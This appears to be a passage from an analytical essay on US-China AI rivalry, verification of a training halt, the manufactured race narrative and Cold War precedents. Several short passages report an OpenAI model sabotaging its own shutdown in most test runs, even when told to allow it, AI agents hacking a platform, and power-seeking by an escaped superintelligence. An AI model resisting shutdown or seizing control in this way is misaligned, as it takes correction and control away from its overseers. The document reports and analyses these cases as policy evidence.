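A costly signal may also have less effect on the rival than the sender expects. HKU's page describes three experiments in which Quek tested signals of resolve, meaning willingness to stand firm. Players with high resolve were more likely to pay a cost to show it, but their opponents did not give way as the players had expected. Leaders also interpret signals with their advisers. In a large experiment by Carly Wayne, Kertzer and others, groups initially rated an adversary's resolve higher than individuals did, and they changed their view less in response to new information. Both findings concern resolve, so they are only indirect evidence about signals of restraint. But if advisers who already expect China to cheat respond similarly, even a costly concession may not change their minds much.

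### What inspection gives away

If inspection let each government see at once that the other had resumed training, neither would have to trust the other's promises or guess at its intentions. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019) proves that if inspection revealed nothing militarily useful, states could always make a deal, however tempting it was to cheat. With perfect monitoring, a state could respond to its rival's arming just as it would have without a deal, so signing would not have weakened it.

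This partly answers the argument that a state which has stopped developing AI cannot retaliate against a secret project. The state would not need to retaliate if it could resume as soon as its rival did. But it would have to restart as fast as its rival, which would be difficult if its engineers had dispersed or its chips were in the wrong place.

Inspections that assure one side that the other is complying may also show it where the other's bases are weak or how to attack them. Coe and Vaynman call this the transparency–security trade-off. A deal needs enough openness to deter cheating, but not so much that the inspecting side would do better to use what it learned against the other side.

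Suppose a state would gain 10 by cheating successfully and lose 20 if caught. Inspectors can deter it if they have more than a one-in-three chance of catching it. If successful cheating were worth 100, they would need more than a five-in-six chance. Now suppose that inspections good enough to catch 60 per cent of cheating would also reveal how to destroy the state's missiles. The state could safely accept the inspections needed to deter cheating in the first case, but not in the second.

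A government persuaded that superintelligence would probably kill everyone sees less to gain from secretly building one, so moderate inspection might be enough to deter it. But its rival cannot verify that belief, so the rival will ask for the level of inspection needed to stop a government that thinks it can win.

Iraq is Coe and Vaynman's clearest case. It had suspended its nuclear, biological and chemical weapons programmes by 1996, yet it continued to obstruct the most intrusive inspections. Saddam Hussein's government believed the United States would use information from them to help overthrow it. American intelligence agencies knew Iraq had hidden such work before and presumed it was still doing so. Iraq was telling the truth about its weapons but could not safely prove it, and this failure contributed to the 2003 war.

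Between the world wars, France wanted inspections to make sure Germany stayed weak, while Britain feared inspections would expose British military weaknesses. The great powers managed to limit large warships, which spies could count without inspections. Most Cold War agreements likewise covered weapons that each side could monitor by itself. Together these three cases account for almost 40 per cent of the world's arming over two centuries, so the problem extends beyond unusually secretive dictators.

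States do sometimes accept inspection. Vaynman, in *Enemies in Agreement*, counts about 225 arms control agreements of all kinds since 1713. She argues that doubt about an adversary can help states reach agreement. A government that is 90 per cent sure its rival would cheat will not sign anything. If events reduce that to 50 per cent, an agreement with strong inspections may become worth the risk. An advocate in Washington would therefore need to show only that Beijing might be trustworthy and that inspectors would find out in time if it was not.

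### The Soviet biological weapons programme

The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all supported the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which banned the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons but did not provide for inspections. A country that suspected a violation could complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

The Soviet government signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then greatly expanded its biological weapons programme. Much of the work took place in Biopreparat, an organization founded in the early 1970s that appeared to make civilian medicines. Tens of thousands of people eventually worked in the programme, on diseases including anthrax, plague and smallpox. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than sixty people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and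 American officials suspected the truth but could not prove it.

Britain and the United States learned how large the Soviet biological weapons programme was only after Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of Biopreparat's institutes, defected in 1989. Russian president Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992.

The United States was persuaded that biological weapons were dangerous and not worth having, so it renounced them in 1969 and destroyed its stockpile. But Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of the Soviet organization Biopreparat, later wrote that he and his colleagues had not believed the American announcement. They had no way to check it, and they knew from their own organization how easily a state could hide such work.

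Later attempts to add inspections ran into the trade-off that Coe and Vaynman describe. Russia, Britain and the United States agreed in 1992 to visit one another's laboratories, but the visits soon stopped amid disputes over access to military sites and commercial secrets. In 2001 the United States rejected a proposed inspection system for the whole convention, partly because it might expose trade secrets and American biodefence work.

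### Seeing the rival's side

If distrust comes from misunderstanding, a persuader might ask each government to imagine how its actions look to the other. According to *Perspective Taking Through Partisan Eyes*, many scholars and commentators believe this would promote peace, and the idea has influenced the foreign policy of two Democratic US administrations.

Kertzer, Ryan Brutger and Kai Quek tested for security-dilemma thinking, in which people regard their own side's actions as defensive and fail to realize how the other side sees them. Their parallel survey experiments on the American and Chinese publics, published in 2024, found signs of it in both countries, especially among Chinese respondents. Taking the other country's perspective changed which policies people preferred, but often towards escalation instead of cooperation. It could backfire when people saw a threat to their identity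 or goals.

One explanation is that people who try to see things as an adversary does rely on what they already believe about it. An American who thinks China wants to dominate Asia may put herself in the place of a Chinese general and think of several ways to do it. In *Perceiving a Competitor*, a review for the US Army War College, Abbe (2026) warns that taking a rival's perspective can worsen security-dilemma thinking when people already feel highly threatened. She recommends seeking evidence of what the rival thinks and testing one's assumptions against it.

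The direction of the effect is still in dispute. *Patriotism or Pressure?* (2025), a preprint reanalysing survey experiments from the two countries, reports that taking the other side's perspective reduced support for escalation, but that little of the reduction came from changes in security-dilemma thinking.

Explaining the security dilemma to people does not seem to solve it either. Bell and Quek (2025), in *How Intractable is Security Dilemma Thinking?*, surveyed Americans and Chinese in 2020 and 2023. They prompted some respondents to consider that the dilemma affects both sides, and others to consider trade ties, nuclear weapons or the difference between offensive and defensive arms. None of these prompts easily reduced people's sense of threat. Advocates should therefore not expect to free a government from the dilemma by explaining it, although these were brief prompts given to the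 public, and a leader might learn more from months of talks with her counterpart.

### When the adversary makes the offer

A good proposal can also fail because of who makes it, an effect psychologists call reactive devaluation. In a Cold War study by Constance Stillinger, Lee Ross and colleagues, Americans judged a plan for deep cuts in both superpowers' nuclear weapons. Among those told it came from President Reagan, 90 per cent thought it was even-handed or favoured the United States. The figure was 80 per cent among those told it came from unnamed policy analysts and 44 per cent among those told it came from Gorbachev.

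Some of that suspicion is reasonable, since Gorbachev would probably not have proposed a plan that was bad for the Soviet Union. But people can be more suspicious than is reasonable. In a later study led by Ifat Maoz, Israeli Jews thought less of a peace proposal that their own government had written when researchers told them it was Palestinian.

Advisers may not correct a leader's biases. In three large experiments on group decisions, Kertzer and colleagues found that groups were as prone as individuals to reactive devaluation (valuing a proposal less because an adversary made it) and similar biases. Having a leader made no significant difference, and diverse groups did about as well as uniform ones.

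China's 2025 proposals for international AI governance have met with suspicion. Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, argue that Beijing wants AI arms control because it intends to cheat and because slowing everyone else would help it catch up. Chinese officials can be just as suspicious of American calls for a slowdown. Neither side can dismiss the other's suspicion as mere bias, because a state that is behind might gain from a pause and the leader might want one to protect its position.

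The Cold War results suggest that governments would judge a proposed halt more fairly if it came from neutral scientists or a third country. But having a neutral proposer would not show them whether the rival meant to comply.

### What inspectors of AI would have to see

To verify a halt, each government would need to know where the other's advanced chips were, what its data centres were doing with them, and whether any training run exceeded the limit. Scher and colleagues think verification is practical because developers need thousands of expensive, specialized chips to train a frontier model, and few companies can make them. Governments could trace chips through sales records, electricity use, intelligence work and inspections. Inspectors would then have to tell whether a data centre was training a new model or running an existing one.

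Coe and Vaynman's reasoning implies that large training runs should be among the easier things to limit. They compare a ban on producing nuclear material with a ban on turning it into weapons. Production requires a few large plants, whereas a state could make the weapons quickly at many military bases. A data centre with thousands of chips resembles one of those plants. But it may also hold military systems and valuable commercial models, and inspectors with continuous access to the chips might learn about both. This trade-off between verification and secrecy would be worse in China, where the state keeps more secrets about its economy and politics.

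Better technology could reduce what inspectors need to see. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) proposes sealing each AI chip in a tamper-resistant case with a second processor that reports whether the chip's use complies with the rules. A foreign government could then confirm compliance without reading the model or its data.

A convinced government would still have to trust the device. A rival might hide a flaw in the design, so Aarne and Petrie suggest that each bloc could supply its own processor, with the chip working only if the two processors agreed. They also suggest taking apart one finished device in a thousand. If a cheat had tampered with 5,000 devices, this would catch at least one of them more than 99 per cent of the time, but if the cheat had tampered with only 100, it would do so less than 10 per cent of the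 time. These detection rates are reassuring for secret training runs, which need many chips, but stealing a powerful model might require tampering with only one.

Dodge and Hochberg reject the whole approach. They say that arms control works by counting weapons and capping their number, whereas AI is a general-purpose technology. The same model can write a legal brief in the morning and a fraudulent email at noon, with no change that an inspector could see. They also point to chip smuggling and to Chinese organizations that sought access to restricted American chips through cloud services. (They disclose that the AI model Claude largely wrote the section containing this argument.)

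Dodge and Hochberg's example is a strong objection to a treaty on how states use AI, but a weaker one to a limit on training. An inspector can count the chips used to train a model without knowing what the model will write. Dodge and Hochberg want the United States to deny China advanced chips, and they think control of the supply chain could remain effective for five to ten years. The concentration of chipmaking that would make this policy possible would also help inspectors, though smuggling is a problem for both the policy and inspections.

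The size of a training run may not remain a reliable guide to a model's capability. Barnett and Scher (2025) note in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* that AI projects are easy to see now because they use so many chips, but that this could change. As algorithms improve, developers can build equally capable models with less computing power. MIRI's proposed agreement therefore also restricts research, but research is much harder to monitor than a data centre. A few people could develop a better algorithm in an ordinary office, just as Soviet scientists could develop weapons in what looked like a medical laboratory.

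Persuasion might also help here by reaching the people inside a secret project. Scher and colleagues include whistleblowers among their means of detection, and an engineer who believed her work could kill everyone would have a strong reason to become one. But Pasechnik defected about fifteen years after the Soviet programme began to expand, and a secret AI project might finish much sooner.

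## Whether the interest in racing was itself created by persuasion

American officials may want to beat China to superintelligence partly because somebody convinced them that China was trying to get there first. If so, somebody else might be able to convince them otherwise. Game theorists usually take a government's goals as given and ask how it will pursue them, so an advocate of restraint who reasons this way has to work around each state's interest in racing instead of trying to change it.

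### Whether states have to be rivals

Realists, who form one of the main schools of international relations, believe that rivalry between states follows from the distribution of power. In Kenneth Waltz's version, no world government protects states from one another, so each must look after its own security and watch what others could do to it. The United States and China are the two strongest states, and AI could make either of them stronger. A realist would therefore expect them to compete over AI regardless of what companies or commentators told their leaders.

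Wendt (1992), in *Anarchy is what States Make of it*, agreed that states compete but disputed the reason. He pointed out that British missiles meant something different to the United States than Soviet missiles did. The lack of a world government cannot explain this difference, since it applies to both countries. Wendt argued that states learn whom to fear from their dealings with one another, and that their interests depend on what they have learned, a view known as constructivism. A realist could answer that Britain was the weaker country and needed American protection, so their friendship itself reflected the distribution of power.

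Wendt described three kinds of relationship. In a competitive one, a state sees its rival's gain as its own loss. In an individualistic one, it cares only about its own gains. In a cooperative one, it treats the other's security as its own concern.

We can express the difference by adding some share of the rival's payoff to a state's own payoff, or subtracting it. In the earlier race with no risk of catastrophe, each state got 4 if both held back and 2 if both raced. If only one raced, it got 5 and the other got 0.

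| Share of the rival's payoff a state counts | Relationship | Its best choice |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | Competitive | Race, whatever the rival does |
| 0 | Individualistic | Race, whatever the rival does |
| 0.5 | Partly cooperative | Do what the rival does |
| 1 | Fully cooperative | Hold back, whatever the rival does |

If each state adds between a quarter and two-thirds of the other's payoff to its own, the race becomes a stag hunt, in which each does better to hold back only if the other does, even if AI is perfectly safe. Above two-thirds, each does better to hold back whatever the other does. At a weight of −1, each state cares only about its lead over the other, so evidence of danger makes no difference, because a catastrophe that ruins both countries leaves neither ahead. An advocate might therefore achieve as much by changing how leaders see the rival as by changing what they believe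 about AI.

Wendt conceded, though, that when states first meet, perhaps only those that put themselves first can survive. In that case, he wrote, realists may be right to treat interests as fixed, even if states learned those interests.

### How Washington came to see a race

In 2017 China's government published a plan to become a world leader in AI by 2030. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, an article from spring 2026, dates American fears of losing such a race to that year and describes how companies used them. When senators questioned Facebook's Mark Zuckerberg in 2018 after a privacy scandal, he warned that restricting work on technologies like facial recognition would make American companies fall behind Chinese ones. In 2024 a website funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz opposed a Californian bill on safety testing, saying it would "let China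 take the lead on AI". OpenAI later used China to support every proposal in its comments on the Trump administration's AI plan, mentioning the country more than 30 times.

Sam Altman of OpenAI made a more specific claim in 2017. According to a *New Yorker* report that Transformer cites, he warned American intelligence officials of a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said his company would need billions of dollars of public money to match it. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. Under the theory of cheap talk, listeners should discount a claim when the speaker stands to gain by it, as this official did.

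Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher who worked on the study behind Transformer's article, goes further in his chapter *The Most Dangerous Fiction*. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes his argument that the race "began as" a fiction and largely remains one, because a race needs at least two competitors trying to win. Rendall and colleagues quote his view that the story is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors".

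Researchers disagree about which actors did most to create the interest in racing. AI Now Institute's *AI Arms Race 2.0* mainly blames people with industry motives who wanted to resist regulation. *Analysing the US-China “AI Cold War” Narrative*, by He and Heeks, puts more weight on state actors and policy commentators who saw AI as vital to national security. Both could be right if companies tied their requests to a fear that officials already had. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, told Transformer of an "open secret" in Washington: "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done".

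Some people who worried about AI catastrophe helped spread the idea of racing. Jason Matheny, who had researched existential risk at Oxford, was among those whose work led to the Biden administration's 2022 controls on chip exports to China. Open Philanthropy, a foundation concerned with global catastrophes, funded two of the research organizations that seem to have influenced the administration. It is also the main funder of Transformer, as the article discloses. Many in these circles thought that AGI might arrive soon and give lasting dominance to whoever had it first. The officials who accepted this tried to keep China from developing AGI but did not stop American development. Their response supports the earlier worry that warning a government about AI's power can make it want AI more.

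The Trump administration still wanted to win the AI race against China but changed what it counted as winning. Its adviser David Sacks wanted the world to run on American technology, and preferred that Chinese AI systems run on American chips than that China make its own chips. Another adviser, Sriram Krishnan, called the idea of imminent AGI a harmful distraction. The goal of beating China thus stayed the same even though some officials' beliefs about AGI and chips had reversed. This suggests that persuasion can change what countries compete for, and how they compete, more easily than it can change the rivalry itself.

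### Whether China is running the same race

China's published plans do not describe a race to superintelligence. Its main national strategy, the AI+ Initiative, concerns the use of AI across industry and does not mention AGI. In the five-year plan released in March 2026, China says only that it will "explore development paths" for AGI. The state has not pooled the country's computing power in one project, which a serious national attempt would probably require. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Kristy Loke wrote in The Wire China in 2025 that most of China's influential policy advisers doubted that AGI was imminent.

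The technology researcher Alvin Wang Graylin makes a similar case in *The Myth of the AI Race, With Alvin Wang Graylin*, a 2026 Council on Foreign Relations podcast. He says China wants AI that is good enough to use in most of its industry, and that only one or two of its labs think about AGI as American ones do. He also rejects the claim that China would never slow down for safety. China's internet regulator has checked more than 700 models before release, and Chinese law makes AI companies liable for harm.

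This evidence concerns China's stated goals, and a published plan would not reveal a secret programme. An American defence planner would also consider China's capabilities. Graylin himself says Chinese developers come within 2 or 3 per cent of American ones on benchmark tests while spending less than a tenth as much. A Chinese food-delivery company trained a very large model on 50,000 domestically made chips. A country that close to the frontier could change its goal quickly, so a worried planner might prepare for a race even if she accepted Graylin's account of China's present intentions.

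### Rivalry that needed no lobbyists

Some official statements from China sound competitive too. The slides *AGI* (Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2019) quote the 2017 plan's aim of building "China's first-mover advantage" in AI. The Chinese government has since announced a trillion yuan of investment in AI and robotics, and has reportedly warned leading AI specialists not to travel to the United States.

American officials are more explicit. The White House's 2025 AI Action Plan begins by declaring a race for "global dominance". The year before, a commission that advises Congress on China had recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI, as Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note. In *The AI Race Isn't Real* (2026), the law professors Arbel and Tokson quote the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, as saying that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Democrats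 and Republicans both use the language of a race, and *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) argues that it has led them to sacrifice regulation at home.

Such statements could be the result of lobbying, so they cannot establish what caused the rivalry. The capabilities of AI are better evidence. Dodge and Hochberg describe a spying campaign, disclosed by Anthropic in November 2025, in which a Chinese state-sponsored group had an AI system carry out 80 to 90 per cent of the work. The campaign attacked about thirty organizations and got into roughly four. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its Mythos Preview model had found thousands of unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers. Any intelligence service would want such a tool and fear a rival that had one, even if no company had lobbied politicians.

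Dodge and Hochberg think the two states would compete over AI in any case, because they want different world orders and disagree over matters such as Taiwan. Even Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke accept that this competition is inevitable for now. The stronger claim that both states are racing towards a single goal, AGI, seems to be much more a product of persuasion.

But a belief can become true once governments act on it. Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI "race"?* (2026) points out that American chip controls have given China a reason to build a fully self-reliant chip supply chain. Graylin adds that the controls forced the Chinese company DeepSeek to find cheaper ways of training models. By May 2026, when Zhang (2026) wrote about a coming summit between the two countries' leaders, chips, models and technical standards had become matters for their governments to bargain over. Arbel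 and Tokson conclude that talk of a race "manufactures" a security dilemma, since each side's investment looks to the other like proof of hostile intent. At a conference in Shanghai in 2025, a Chinese participant complained that the opening line of the American plan made it very hard to argue for safeguards in China.

### The trouble with calling the race unreal

Arbel and Tokson argue that there is no finish line, because AI knowledge spreads too quickly for anyone to keep a lead. OpenAI released o1, its first model built to reason at length before answering, in September 2024. It kept its methods secret, but rivals learned from the release that the approach worked, and DeepSeek had a comparable model four months later. Arbel and Tokson admit that some technologies spread slowly, such as stealth aircraft and the machines that print the most advanced chips, where a few countries have kept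 their lead for decades. They also recognize that self-improving AI might give a lasting lead, but doubt that it would improve fast enough.

These arguments are a problem for anyone who wants a halt. They make racing look pointless by making AI look more like an ordinary technology, but the case for a halt depends on superintelligence being unlike anything before it. Graylin doubts that superintelligence would let one country rule the world. A minister who agreed with him might worry less about both China and superintelligence.

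Arbel and Tokson avoid this problem by treating superintelligence separately. They accept that it could bring enormous advantages, but call building it before anyone can control it "a race toward a brick wall". An advocate can consistently hold both views. However, Ó hÉigeartaigh warns that leaders who think superintelligence is a fantasy will still want to stay ahead in an important "normal" technology, and will do some of the same things they would do in a race to superintelligence. If superintelligence is close, ordinary competition might be enough to produce it.

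### The letter to Roosevelt

In the best-known case of scientists alerting a government to a new technology, they argued for starting a weapons programme. In the summer of 1939 the Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard, a refugee from fascism, feared that Germany would build an atomic bomb. He helped Albert Einstein draft a letter warning President Franklin Roosevelt that uranium might make "extremely powerful bombs" possible. Einstein added that Germany had stopped selling uranium and its physicists were studying it, as the Department of Energy's *August 2, 1939* recounts.

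Alexander Sachs, an economist who knew the president, worried that Roosevelt might overlook the letter, so he waited to deliver it in person on 11 October and stressed the danger of the research in German hands, according to the Library of Congress (2020). OSTI's *Einstein's Letter (1939)*, another official history, says that Roosevelt was noncommittal at first and worried about finding the money. He agreed over breakfast the next morning because he thought the United States could not risk letting Hitler be the only one with such a weapon.

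The letter achieved less than its fame suggests. Roosevelt set up a committee, which first received $6,000, a step the Carnegie Endowment (2005) calls cautious. *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, the government's own account of the bomb project, puts total approved spending at about $300,000 by November 1941. A single radiation laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had several million dollars by then. The government decided to enlarge the uranium programme that December, after separate British and American reviews had found a bomb feasible. Sachs's argument had led to a small investigation, whose results helped to justify the larger programme.

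Szilard's group had also tried restraint. In the spring of 1939 they asked physicists to stop publishing research on nuclear fission so that Germany could not use it. Leading American and British scientists agreed, but Frédéric Joliot in France refused, and most publication continued for about another year. Joliot's refusal was enough to defeat the plan, whereas bomb research needed only one president's approval. In 1940 American scientists set up a voluntary system for keeping such papers out of their journals, which worked very well. It did not depend on foreign agreement, and it helped keep useful knowledge from a possible enemy.

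Roosevelt could act on Einstein's warning without trusting anyone. If Germany was building a bomb, he needed one too, and if it was not, he would lose only a little money. He already feared Hitler. Scientists who later asked governments to hold weapons back had a harder task. The fear behind his warning was mistaken, since Germany never came close to a bomb. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Virtual Tour*, Einstein later said he would have "never lifted a finger" if he had known that the Germans would fail.

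### Giving restraint an enemy

Advocates could try to give restraint the same appeal by presenting loss of control as a threat to the state itself. Rendall and colleagues warn that a superintelligence that escaped human control might come to rule states. They note that the reasons for expecting advanced AI to seek power resemble realist theory, since power helps both governments and machines achieve almost any goal. A president who thinks like a realist could therefore see an uncontrolled AI as a new rival that her own country's companies are building.

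This argument does not require her to care about humanity in general. An advocate could copy Sachs and start by asking only for a committee and a modest budget to test whether American systems stay under control. The United States could run these tests alone, and bad results would justify a larger effort. The Chinese government already checks what chatbots say before the public can use them. It might therefore be especially receptive to a warning about AI that nobody can control, although there is little direct evidence of this.

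The comparison with 1939 fails at the next stage, because an American bomb could answer a German one, but an American halt would not stop a Chinese superintelligence. The Lowy Institute's *Nuclear fallacy* describes a "suicide region" in which both governments know that the technology is unsafe but fear the other's success even more. Superintelligence is also harder to picture as an enemy than Hitler, who had just invaded Poland when Sachs met Roosevelt. Rendall and colleagues expect many policymakers to dismiss it as science fiction. Real incidents, such as OpenAI's agents hacking the AI platform Hugging Face in 2026, could change that.

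Even people who take such evidence seriously may still interpret it in terms of the rivalry they already see. Dodge and Hochberg describe tests in which an OpenAI model sabotaged its own shutdown in 79 of 100 runs, and in 7 of 100 when researchers explicitly told it to allow the shutdown. They conclude that AI is starting to act to protect itself and that controlling its spread is extremely important, yet they recommend that the United States develop AI as quickly as possible.

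An advocate might do better with such readers by arguing that racing helps China. If Chinese companies can match an American breakthrough within months, each advance soon makes China stronger too. That gives an official who fears China a reason to slow down, but an even better reason to guard American models more closely and keep racing.

### Room for both sides to argue

If persuasion helped create the interest in racing, advocates of restraint have more arguments available than realists allow. They can dispute claims about China's aims and the value of a lead, as well as about how dangerous AI is. They are more likely to change the belief in a sprint to AGI than the rivalry itself, because the belief is more specific and some American officials already reject it.

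Opponents of restraint can also use persuasion. In spring 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders appeared with two Chinese scientists to call for international cooperation on AI regulation. The head of the American Edge Project, an advocacy group funded by Meta, replied that China was running a propaganda campaign against American data centres and that politicians like Sanders were "walking right into it". Such a reply can make the call for restraint look like evidence of Chinese influence, so officials discount it before they consider the reasons for it.

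The side that favours racing also has to persuade fewer governments, because if either country races, the other could start racing again. Opponents of racing would have to overcome what governments have already done because of the race. American officials could change their minds about China's intentions fairly quickly, but China would still have good reason to build its own chip industry in case they changed them back.

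## How agencies, firms and legislators keep a programme going

A president who is persuaded to restrain AI development still has to get her own government to carry out that decision. The payoff models treat each country as one person who either races or holds back, but companies, military commands, laboratories and members of Congress all shape American AI development. Most of them will not have heard the argument that changed her mind, and many would lose money or influence if she acted on it.

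### Why leaders get less than they order

Graham Allison's *Conceptual Models and the Cuban Missile Crisis* (1968) proposes two alternatives to treating a nation as a single rational decision-maker, as most explanations of foreign policy do. In the organizational model, a government is a loose alliance of large organizations that follow their own routines. Leaders choose among the options these organizations have prepared, and can "substantially disturb, but not substantially control" what the organizations do. In the bureaucratic model, the people at the top bargain with one another, and the result may be something none of them wanted.

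Organizations tend to judge their own health by their staff and budget. Kennedy's first budget gave the US Air Force about 4 per cent more money, but the Air Force protested loudly because its share of military spending had fallen. Careers also help keep programmes going. Air Force officers won promotion through long service to its mission, trained as fliers and spent their days with other fliers. Allison therefore thought the Air Force would predictably keep looking for new manned bombers.

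Leaders also depend on these organizations for information. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, Kennedy wanted to know whether a small, precise air strike could destroy the Soviet missiles. The Air Force had classed the missiles as mobile, so it planned a much larger attack of up to 500 flights and said it could not guarantee that a small strike would destroy them all. Kennedy chose a naval blockade. The following week, civilian experts found that moving the missiles would take six days, which made a small strike look more practical. The Air Force's answer had steered the president away from using force, so an agency's control of information doesn't always favour the more aggressive policy.

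Historians have disputed Allison's account of the crisis. Bernstein, in *Understanding Decisionmaking, U.S. Foreign Policy, and the Cuban Missile Crisis*, contends that even the revised 1999 edition of Allison's book does not explain the crisis. But the organizational model implies that if no agency has prepared a plan for halting frontier AI development, a newly convinced president will not have one ready to choose.

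### Domestic interests and prestige

Scott Sagan (1996), in *Why Do States Build Nuclear Weapons?*, applied similar reasoning to the spread of nuclear weapons. The usual explanation was security, since a state whose rival has nuclear weapons wants its own or the protection of an ally that has them. Sagan added two other explanations, that nuclear weapons can serve the interests of particular scientists, officers and politicians, and that they can symbolise a modern and important nation.

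In the domestic explanation, a programme often starts with scientists, who propose a weapon because it is technically exciting and brings in money. They find officers whose branch of the military would operate it, and together they win over politicians by playing up the foreign threat and playing down the cost. Foreign threats are real in this account, but they serve mainly as "windows of opportunity through which parochial interests can jump".

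Sagan's main example is India, which fought a war with China in 1962 and saw China test a nuclear bomb in 1964. American intelligence agencies thought India could test one by 1967 or 1968, but it did not until 1974. In the meantime, Indian officials argued over whether to build one. Prime Minister Lal Bahadur Shastri opposed a bomb, partly because of estimates that an arsenal would cost $42 million to $84 million. Homi Bhabha, the head of the atomic energy commission, said that fifty bombs would cost less than $21 million, but his figure left out the reactors and the plants for separating plutonium.

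Shastri compromised by allowing secret preparations for a "peaceful" nuclear explosion. Bhabha's successor opposed the work and stopped it, but he died in 1971, and scientists who wanted a bomb then lobbied Indira Gandhi, prime minister since 1966. She approved a test after consulting a few advisers and scientists. Nobody asked the armed forces how they would use the weapon, and the defence minister learned of the final decision only ten days before the explosion. Gandhi had been very unpopular, but her support rose by a third in the month after the test. Among literate adults who knew of the test, 90 per cent said they were personally proud of it.

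Sagan concedes that nobody knows why Gandhi approved the test. A 2025 reply, *Examining Contending Explanatory Models of Nuclear Proliferation*, argues that security concerns themselves shape domestic politics and ideas of prestige. That seems right about India, since Bhabha's case would have been much weaker without a nuclear-armed China next door. But India waited ten years after that threat appeared in 1964, a delay that the struggle among its officials explains and the threat does not.

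The Indian case also shows that a programme can depend heavily on who runs the agency. One director stopped the work without any treaty or change in the Chinese threat, and the work resumed after he died. An advocate of restraint might therefore achieve a good deal by convincing the head of an AI agency, but could not count on the restraint lasting after that person was gone.

### A thousand missiles for a gap that did not exist

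In the late 1950s many Americans feared that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles. In late 1957 Air Force intelligence expected the Soviet Union to have 500 by 1960, while the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) expected 100. The Soviet Union had deployed two by the end of 1960. The Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny* explains that until January 1960 the official estimates covered what the Soviet Union could build, rather than what it probably would build. The Air Force benefited from the high numbers because they justified more American missiles, and Kennedy used them in his election campaign.

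Once politicians had campaigned on the claim of a missile gap, correcting it was awkward. Soon after Kennedy took office, the country's top military officer, General Lyman Lemnitzer, told a congressional committee that the gap might favour the United States. The committee's Democratic chairman telephoned the new defence secretary, Robert McNamara, to complain that Lemnitzer had made the president and his party look like liars.

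On 21 September 1961, with much better information, the intelligence agencies made a "sharp downward revision" to their estimate of Soviet launchers, to between 10 and 25, which was still too high (*Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces*, 1961, a secret estimate published by the State Department). Within days the White House received a plan to have 900 Minuteman missiles in underground silos by 1967 and 1,000 by 1968. The table shows how widely Americans differed on the right number of missiles.

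| Who | Land-based long-range missiles |
|---|---|
| President Eisenhower, before the Soviet satellite Sputnik | 20 to 40 |
| Jerome Wiesner, Kennedy's science adviser | Roughly ten times as many |
| McNamara, September 1961 | 1,000 Minuteman by 1968 |
| Air Force proposal, 1961 | 2,300 Minuteman in silos by 1967 |
| General Thomas Power, head of the bomber and missile command | 10,000 Minuteman |

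McNamara's plan contains serious strategic arguments. In *Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Kennedy*, he argued for enough missiles to strike Soviet bases after an attack while keeping others in reserve to threaten cities. He thought a force able only to destroy cities would do too little to protect America's allies or limit the damage if war began by accident. He also rejected a force large enough to disarm the Soviet Union, because it would probably be impossible to build and might provoke an arms race.

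He was right that the Soviet force would grow. The memorandum put it at 25 to 50 launchers, more than the new estimate, but was mainly about the future force, which the CIA and others expected to reach 200 to 400 by mid-1964. By about 1969 the Soviet Union had more than a thousand. Part of that growth may have been a response to the American build-up, so it does not prove that the build-up was necessary.

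Other parts of the memorandum suggest that McNamara could have waited. He was confident that the United States would notice a larger Soviet build-up in time to respond, and he was expanding the factories to make more than 60 missiles a month. He also calculated that the bigger forces the Air Force and Navy wanted would cost about $10 billion more over five years and add little. In the middle case for 1965, either his force or theirs would destroy 80 per cent of the floor space in Soviet cities and industry. But his tables did not compare his plan with a smaller one.

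McNamara did not lower his target that autumn in response to the new intelligence. The military chiefs told Kennedy in October that the United States was ahead, and in November they argued for more pessimistic assumptions about how many American missiles would survive an attack. McNamara then raised his goal for 1967 from 1,000 to 1,100, counting some mobile missiles that the Air Force later dropped. Two years later he cut the 1967 goal by 150, partly to allow "a more orderly deployment", according to *Memorandum from Gordon to President Johnson, December 9*. The United States eventually built 1,000. A later plan, *Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Johnson*, kept that number but proposed giving 400 of the missiles several warheads each, so the force could grow without new silos.

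The journalist David Halberstam later reported that Kennedy had asked McNamara why he wanted 950 missiles when White House advisers thought fewer would do. McNamara agreed with the advisers, but said 950 was the smallest number he could take to Congress "without getting murdered". The story is second-hand, but Desmond Ball's *Politics and Force Levels* (1980), the main scholarly history of the decision, also traces the number largely to bargaining with the Air Force and Congress. A Pentagon adviser later said that a thousand was simply a round number.

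Security still explains why the United States built a large missile force. The National Park Service's *The Kennedy Administration and the First Minuteman Deployment* places the missiles in the context of the crises over Berlin in 1961 and Cuba in 1962, when war seemed possible. Sagan notes that realists accept that bureaucratic battles may decide whether a state builds 500 missiles or 1,000, but expect its officials to agree that they must respond to a rival's weapons.

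Even on the realist view, bargaining at home could ruin a plan for AI restraint, because restraint also depends on where numerical limits are set. A convinced president might ask for a strict limit on the computing power used in training but have to accept a much higher one. She would have kept her promise to act, but the limit would be so high that every current project could continue and the race would go on.

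### The bomber that came back

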